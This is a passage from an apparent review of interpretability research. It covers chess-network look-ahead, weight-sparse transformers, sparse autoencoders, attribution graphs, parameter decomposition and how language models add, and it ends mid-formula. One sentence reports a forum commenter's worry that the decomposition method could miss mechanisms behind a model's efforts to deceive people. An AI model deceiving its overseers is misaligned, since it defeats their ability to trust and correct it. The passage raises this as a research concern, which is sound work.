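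They then traced how the information travels. One attention head often carries it from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero cut the probability of the right move from, for example, 50% to 18% or lower. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A simple readout trained on the network's activations predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

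These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions. But the puzzles were a small and unusual selection with many sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Jenner and colleagues also had no precise description of how the look-ahead works. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the findings to as many as seven moves ahead and gave evidence that the network considers several lines of play. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

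### Solutions found and then overridden

We can find an algorithm in a network without knowing when it will determine the network's output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move, as if the later layers added nothing. Playing strength, measured by the Elo ratings used for chess players, rose unevenly with depth. It was 1,082 after 11 of the 15 layers and 2,268 at the output.

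Sandmann and colleagues used the same kind of filtering as Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. In 87% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The same three kinds of test confirmed that the look-ahead mechanism was working in these positions. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that forecasts results rated the position after the correct move higher.

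The late layers favoured safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network chose the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly predicted the network's original move in every puzzle. Any partial explanation has this problem, because the part it omits may decide the outcome.

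In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced both the attention and MLP layers in Leela with sparse versions, in which few components are active at a time. They report that the sparse versions capture the network's main computation and reveal tactical considerations that they could verify by intervening. They still describe the internal computation of such networks as "largely opaque".

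Nobody can yet say what percentage of Leela's play these findings explain. They show that certain squares, heads and preferences matter in certain positions, but they are far from enough to predict the network's move in an ordinary game, whereas the explanation of the modular addition network is enough to calculate its answer. Some of the skill may also be familiarity with common positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines another grandmaster-level network, with 270 million weights, which struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

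### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn from a network without a full account of how it works. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to human players. They defined a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the direction with the fewest large entries that satisfied

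v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. For concepts that involve avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could represent better than patterns from human games, and it removed 27.1% of the rest.

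Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The scores show how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

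All four grandmasters improved, but each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles per player, and the fourth grandmaster solved just one more puzzle than before. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 52 afterward. There was no comparison group that studied other positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study is encouraging evidence that people can learn some of the chess knowledge encoded in AlphaZero, but it is too small to establish how much.

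The concepts are hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move and then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had wanted to put the bishop straight away. The detour weakens the pawns around Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in this and related puzzles as a mix of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. Nobody could reproduce AlphaZero's choices from that description alone. The grandmasters learned from examples, drawing on what they already knew about chess.

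### Chess in 4,096 bytes

Leela's network chooses a move in a single pass, so any chess knowledge it uses must be stored in its weights. The weights take up about 218 megabytes at 16 bits each. A program that can search can be far smaller. The Top Chess Engine Championship has held a contest for programs of at most 4,096 bytes, about 1/53,000 the size of Leela's weights. According to Chessdom's *Chess bits*, the entrants play above grandmaster level, and the article's headline gives their standard of play as over 3000 Elo.

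Masaitis, in *4ku 2.0*, gives a more cautious figure for one of the entrants, 4ku. An early version was rated 2552 on CCRL, a list based on games between computer programs. The next version scored 71% against it over 3,000 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 159 points. These ratings show that a tiny program can play very well, but they aren't on the same scale as human ratings or Leela's Lichess rating, so they don't show whether 4ku is stronger than Leela's network without search.

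As kz04px explains in *4ku*, the smallest version is compressed source code, which the computer unpacks and compiles before running it. The 4,096 bytes don't include the compiler or the operating system, but these contain no knowledge of chess, and Leela's network also needs software to run it.

Programs like this run a minimax search for a limited number of moves, then score the resulting positions with a crude formula based on features such as the number of pieces left. By examining many positions before each move, they find tactics that a network without search would have to recognise from its weights. Leela's training, like AlphaZero's, instead stores the results of searches in the weights.

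Search doesn't replace all knowledge. In the discussion thread *4ku 3.0*, players complained that a later version of the program sometimes failed to win with a king and queen against a lone king, which beginners learn to do. In the final of one contest, it had a queen and a rook against a lone king, gave away the rook and drew. It lost the match to a program called ice4 by 12.5 to 11.5. Forcing checkmate can take more moves than the program can search, and a crude formula gives it little guidance on making progress. A few more bytes of knowledge about endings would have helped more than a little extra searching.

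The source code of such a program is short enough for a programmer to read in full, and its method is easy to explain. But the explanation of any particular move can be long, because the move depends on all the positions that the program examined.

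## Language models trained with few connections

The addition and chess networks were ordinary networks that researchers analyzed after training. Researchers can also train a network to be easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

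### Training with most weights at zero

The models were transformers similar to GPT-2, trained to predict Python code written by larger models. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. Unlike networks pruned after training, these models had to learn a computation that worked with few connections. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough.

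Gao and colleagues left one part of the model dense. This part is a table of which tokens tend to follow which, like the one a transformer with no layers learns. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4 million entries. It holds these statistics so that the sparse weights don't have to.

To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They divided the model very finely. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Each node had an adjustable number that determined whether it stayed active or was held at its average value. The search left the model's weights alone and adjusted these numbers to minimise

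task loss + c × (number of active nodes),

where c sets the price of a node. The usual target was a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. At the opening mark, one neuron in an early MLP layer is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive value there raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single mark.

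The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so a person could inspect every one, including the 32 that this task doesn't use.

In the second task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It does this in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the text so far and stores the result as a measure of nesting depth.
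3. A second head compares this measure with a threshold and favours two closing brackets if it is higher.

The model uses the average number of opening brackets per token instead of a count, and this average falls as a list gets longer. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.075, and with one otherwise. After 20 tokens, a list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05 and a nested list with two has 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the model closes it with only one bracket.

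Gao and colleagues predicted this failure on long lists from the circuit and confirmed it in the whole model. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list twice, which it did. The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar capability. These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers had not used long lists to find the circuit.

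The bracket circuit is less self-contained than the first one. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the team simplified it by leaving out components with another 1,217 edges that seemed mostly redundant. They chose three simple-looking circuits to interpret by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

### The trade-off between capability and circuit size

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Pruning Zhang's vision transformers after training had no such effect.

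Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues describe this as moving the capability-interpretability frontier, meaning the smallest circuits that the method can achieve at each level of loss. However, they could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey of the field a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still describes this as a challenge.

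Widening a network adds information even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same because, as with a pruned network, a description has to record their positions. If k of N weights are nonzero and k is much smaller than N, this record takes about

k log₂(N/k) + 1.44k bits.

In a network with 10 million nonzero weights of 16 bits each, recording the values of those weights takes 160 million bits. Recording their positions takes another 81 million bits if the network has a billion weights in total, or 114 million if it has 10 billion. The larger network's description is therefore about 14% longer, and some of its better performance may come from the choice of positions.

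By this measure, the wider models were easier to read although their descriptions were longer.

For a fixed total number of weights, one reason sparsity hurts capability is that a sparse model can hold less information. By the same arithmetic, a dense network with 100 million weights takes 1.6 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero, their values and positions take about 24 million bits. If premise 1 is right, the sparse model should predict less well, so its higher loss doesn't show that capability needs dense connections.

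### Whether the model uses the circuits

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing the correct pronoun needed about 10 nodes.

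The pruned circuits also sometimes worked differently from the full model. One node separated questions from statements in a circuit but not in the full model. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%.

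Drori attributes this to the search method rather than sparse training. The comparison with Gao and colleagues is also imperfect. Drori set inactive nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than holding the nodes at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which inactive nodes take values from other inputs. The 16-fold figure is therefore good evidence that sparse models can do these tasks with fewer parts, but weaker evidence about how they normally do them.

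### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally handles, rather than on a task chosen in advance.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. It shows the most affected passages to a language model, which proposes up to 100 rules in the form of short Python functions. To test a rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies and measures how much of the damage this repairs. It then restores the weight only where the rule does not apply. If these two steps repair shares r and v of the damage, the rule's score is

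the smaller of r and 1 − v.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. The rule must apply to at most half of the text, which excludes rules that are true almost everywhere.

Removing one weight from the Python model raises its average loss by about 0.0004 nats. Restoring the weight only at the words "import" and "from" eliminates the entire increase, while restoring it everywhere else has no effect.

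The researchers tested two sparse and two dense models, then repeated the test on new text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

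In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing because it widened as the test became stricter and persisted whichever of four language models wrote the rules. The percentages are less certain, since the choice of language model could change them by up to about 30 points.

The rules are also very simple. Most check for a particular token or its immediate neighbours, so the method would miss a weight that matters only inside an unfinished string. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Even if 15% of weights passed, a model with 10 million nonzero weights would need 1.5 million rules to cover them. Each rule would be easy to read, but a person would still need a way to organise them.

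### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models would be more useful if they could explain the dense models people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges, small trained maps that convert a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. They trained a sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction.

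They then changed one readable channel in the sparse model and made the corresponding change in the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Changing a channel that helps determine whether a line of code ends in a colon had a smaller effect. Both models had only four layers. The experiments show that the models share some features, but not that they process them in the same way.

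Sparse language models may not use the same circuits as dense ones. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers with about 416 million parameters to write steps of simple logical proofs. The connections in the dense and 75% sparse models' circuits overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance. The circuits' attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but this was mainly because a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

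In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the dense model's own weights and approximate each grid W as a product AB of two grids of mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights, about a third of the original number. The loss was 3.90 at first and 3.44 after they adjusted the remaining weights. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training text, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, only the converted model yielded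 circuits whose removal clearly harmed performance.

Getting a sparse model this way takes much less compute, but the model keeps a third of its weights, far more than one in a thousand. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, where they replaced only one grid.

Attention seems to tolerate much greater sparsity. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use as few links between token positions as possible while keeping loss within a set limit. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges than in the original models. The weights remained dense, so the method simplifies where information moves but not how the MLP layers process it.

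Ordinary MLP layers may also be less tangled than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense model's own neurons give as sparse a description of its activity as sparse autoencoders do, separate networks trained to find features.

### A cost of the method or a need for density

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same capability. The difference could be due to how people train and run sparse models, or it could mean that capability depends on dense computation.

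Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip does this about 16 times as fast as other arithmetic, but scattered zeros prevent it from doing so efficiently. Gao and colleagues expect that even specialised chips could not close the gap, because they would need separate wiring to route each weight. They also think the training method is wasteful, since it leaves many neurons inactive and may not find the best places for the nonzero weights. These problems make sparse models inefficient, but they don't show that a capable model needs more connections.

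Any network can be rewritten to compute the same function with few connections per neuron, but this alone does not make it easier to understand. For example, a chain of 999 units that each add two numbers can replace a neuron that adds 1,000, but most of the new units hold meaningless partial sums. A readable network needs units that correspond to something a person can recognise, and it may need many more units to achieve this.

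Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this tradeoff in small models trained on children's stories. They kept the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active for each token. A language model wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict when the neurons would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons to match the dense model's loss. When the team trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons, as the theory of superposition would predict. Dense computation may therefore be a way of fitting many separate operations into fewer neurons.

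Models can be made interpretable in other ways with less loss of capability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, describes models trained to express their predictions partly through labelled concepts. The loss in capability was small and did not grow as computing power rose a thousandfold. However, the concept layer comes after an ordinary dense transformer, so it can show which concepts influenced a word but not how the model arrived at them.

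The evidence mostly suggests that these models need extra computing power because of today's methods. It is less clear whether better methods would keep large models readable. The 20 tasks test simple rules of Python, and on the harder ones Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

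They also found that training sparse models on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Slow hardware can't explain this. One possibility is that better prediction requires more special cases, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect. Another is that the models had to fit more functions into a fixed number of nonzero weights, so different functions shared parts. In that case, a larger network might separate the functions again, but the method has not yet produced readable models large enough to test this.

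## Breaking ordinary language models into simple parts

Sparse training has so far produced readable circuits only in small models, so researchers who want to understand a capable model usually have to break a dense one into parts after training. They look for simple parts, only a few of which are active at a time, and explain each output by the parts that were active.

An explanation of this kind includes a list of the parts that matter for a single input and a catalogue of all the parts and how they interact. It is easy to shorten the list by lengthening the catalogue. For example, a catalogue with a separate entry for every possible state of the model would need only one entry per input, but nobody would learn anything from it.

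### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations at one point as a combination of a few features from a long list. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),
x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry of z, called a latent, is a candidate feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages that make it active. Because z can be far longer than x, the autoencoder can separate features that superposition has packed into the same neurons.

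In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which uses GPT-4 with all those activations set to zero as its baseline. Zeroing the activations damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

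The team also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error with the same number active. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a complete map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. Each feature is a direction specified by thousands of numbers, so a billion features would take trillions of numbers to write down. Even an unlimited number of latents might leave some error, perhaps because part of the activations is unstructured noise. The error curves fitted better when the researchers assumed this remaining error.

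These counts depend on the size of the autoencoder, so they don't measure the model's own complexity. A larger autoencoder often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Barez and colleagues also list instability as a known problem with the method, since a different random seed can produce different features.

### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computes it. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features, so researchers can trace the effect of one feature on the next without going through the neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones.

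The researchers used the active features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model arrived at one word of its answer to one prompt. The nodes are features, input tokens and possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributed to another. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The method copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

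In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

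When the method works, a trained researcher can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method often fails when the main question is why the model attended to a particular word. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph showed that the model chose B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified B as correct.

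Ameisen and colleagues show how the completeness of a graph depends on its length. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, they pruned the graph to four different sizes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing 99 nodes from the largest graph did little damage, while removing 28 nodes from the third graph did three times as much. The smallest graph might fit on a page, but it leaves out much of what produced the answer.

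The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Identifying the active ones takes only about 540 bytes per token. But studying all 30 million at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 170 years, and it would not explain how attention works.

The catalogue is also incomplete. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with a transcoder of 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, though the test excluded the easiest prompts.

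The features also don't combine easily into an account of the whole model. Many pairs are strongly connected but never active together, so those connections have no effect. Features can be too specific as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model faithfully. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents a software library that lets researchers draw causal graphs for open models too, and its developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but each graph still explains only one prompt.

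### Splitting the weights

Transcoders describe a substitute for the model, and the substitute may work differently. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Part c measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v_c and writes that amount in the direction u_c. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate operations in superposition.

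A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training lowers these estimates so that as few parts as possible count as important, while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when the other parts are weakened or removed. An extra penalty discourages parts that are important on many tokens, because such a part may be performing several unrelated functions.

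The team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 28 million of these into parts and left out the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which holds the rest. They allowed for 38,912 parts, and about 10,000 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 parts were important at each token, or about 2% of the live ones.

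A person who spent a minute on each live part could look at all of them in about three weeks. Many have recognisable roles. For example, one is active on the word "it" and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Once the researchers ignored very low importance values, a language model could identify what a part's examples had in common about as well as it could for transcoder features.

But the decomposition organises the information in the model without compressing it much. Each part needs 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix it comes from, so 10,000 parts take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights. The decomposition helps someone studying a single input, who needs only the 205 parts that matter for that input. Those parts take about 1% to 3% as many numbers as there are weights.

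Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition with room for half, twice and four times as many parts. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were active at least once in a million tokens, and the accuracy hardly changed. Transcoders given more room, by contrast, kept learning additional, narrower features. The stable count is evidence that the method finds divisions that exist in the network, although the count may still depend on other settings, such as the size of the penalties.

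### How much the important parts explain

The researchers measured the model's loss with different parts switched on:

| Parts switched on | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

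The 82% figure shows that the parts add up almost exactly to the original weights. It doesn't show whether a short explanation is enough, because it was measured using all the parts at every token. The short explanation, which uses about 205 parts, recovers 12% or less.

Pretraining compute recovered is a strict measure. Models improve slowly late in training, so a rise in loss of only 0.01 nats means losing 18% of the compute. Keeping only the important parts, rather than all of them, raises loss by 0.22 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The short explanation therefore reproduces most of the model's predictive ability but loses nearly all of what the last 88% of training added. If that late training mainly taught rarer facts and patterns, the explanation leaves those out.

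The result compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, since that autoencoder replaced only one layer and this decomposition covers all four layers of its model. However, GPT-4 is far larger, and the percentages are comparable only if both models were trained about equally efficiently.

### Testing explanations with an adversary

If the parts outside an explanation don't matter, removing any combination of them should make no difference. Removing them all at once is a weaker test because it can miss parts whose effects cancel out. If two parts push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so a faithful explanation has to include both.

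The stricter test also rules out one way to cheat. Someone could invent a separate part for every training example, designed to give the right output for that example when all the other parts are off. This decomposition would be perfectly accurate but reveal nothing about the model. It would fail the stricter test as soon as some of the other parts were switched back on.

Thousands of parts have too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for harmful ones. They let the strength of each part vary between its importance, g, and 1, and adjust the strengths step by step to make the output as different as possible from the original model's. They train the decomposition to withstand this search, which is why the method is called adversarial.

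In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". The researchers looked for the fewest parts that could produce this answer with everything else turned off, and found six, in two groups. One group carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other recognises "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. With only these six parts on, the probability of "her" rose to 90%.

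When the adversary chose the strengths of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.05%, so the six parts are not the whole mechanism. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 parts, and the probability then fell only to 44%. Most of the extra parts probably help make other answers less likely. The researchers traced the main paths through this larger graph but did not try to explain all of it. Drori found a similar problem in weight-sparse models, where small circuits could do a task differently from the full model.

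The decomposition as a whole is only moderately robust, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can ruin the model's predictions. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160 steps. Giving every token equal probability would produce a divergence of at most about 11.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness should be the goal. An adversary can line up many tiny effects that would almost never coincide in practice, much as worst-case errors ruined the short proofs about networks that pick the largest number. But combining explanations requires some robustness. If one set of parts explains one sentence and another set explains a second, both sets together should still explain both sentences. Nobody knows how much robustness this requires, or whether the current decomposition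 has enough.

### Few parts and short computations

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a computation that uses few parameters isn't necessarily short. Their method minimises the number and frequency of the important parts, but people want to understand what those parts do together. Parts interact when their outputs pass through the same neurons, and 205 parts can form about 21,000 pairs. A graph showing how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt doesn't give the rule that connects them, so nobody could use it to calculate the model's output. Early tests suggest that the interactions may be simpler than they could have been, but the researchers call this evidence far from definitive.

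A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises a different worry, that the method favours parts that matter on few tokens, while the mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as those behind a model's efforts to deceive people, might be active on many. The penalty doesn't exclude such parts altogether, since the decomposition found a pair of parts, each important on more than 96% of tokens, that together direct attention to recent words. But that operation is very simple, and a complicated mechanism in constant use would be a harder test.

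The adversarial method also has difficulty with larger models, although its developers describe it in the forum post as more or less ready for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested it on one weight matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. A language model was given five passages, four of which activated the same part, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 62% of the time when the parts came from the paper's own method, which ties each part to a feature in the activations and trains it on the output of its own matrix. These results come from a competing team, which also found that adding the same local training signal improved the adversarial method.

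Cao and colleagues also decomposed one matrix in Qwen-3-8B into 36,864 parts, with an average of 32 active per token. This makes the explanation of each token short, but the full set of parts contains up to 18 times as many numbers as the matrix itself, which has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

### How language models add

Addition is a useful test because the task has a short, well-known description. In the modular addition networks, researchers found a compact mechanism based on rotation. They disagree about whether language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text have a similarly compact mechanism.

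Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and described how the models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron follows a rough rule, such as favouring answers in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and the correct answer is the one most of the rules support. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how models represent numbers. They found directions that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' accuracy, which they took as evidence for the Clock algorithm.

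Ameisen and colleagues found elements of both accounts in Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path through the graph estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, rather than the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6.

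The "6 + 9" features behave like entries in a table, and there is a simple reason why the model needs something like them. A unit that adds a contribution a(x) from the first number to a contribution b(y) from the second can't detect the sum 5 in one step. For any such unit,

[a(1) + b(4)] + [a(2) + b(3)] = [a(1) + b(3)] + [a(2) + b(4)].

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two sums add up to more than twice the threshold. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, and the unit would respond to that sum too. The model avoids this by first recognising particular pairs of digits and then combining them.

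The two accounts overlap. A feature for "ends in 5" repeats every ten numbers, so one can also describe it as a combination of waves. But some features that mattered in Haiku, such as one for sums that begin with 9, have no simple description in terms of waves. Ameisen and colleagues call Haiku's method a "graph of heuristics" because its rough rules build on one another in an orderly way.

Even so, the orderly description of how these models add is long. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems. Feature splitting may have inflated that number, and researchers may eventually use the trigonometric account to replace many of the features with a few waves. The best current evidence is that these models add by a much longer method than the one taught in school. Merullo and colleagues' results for OLMo's arithmetic also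 suggest this.

### Many simple skills with no short total

If even addition consists of many small rules, a whole model may be a very large collection of them. Eric Michaud and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as the quantization model of scaling. "Quantization" here refers to the assumption that models learn in discrete units, called quanta, not to storing weights in fewer bits. Each quantum is a skill or piece of knowledge that a model either has or lacks.

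Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to

k^−(α+1),

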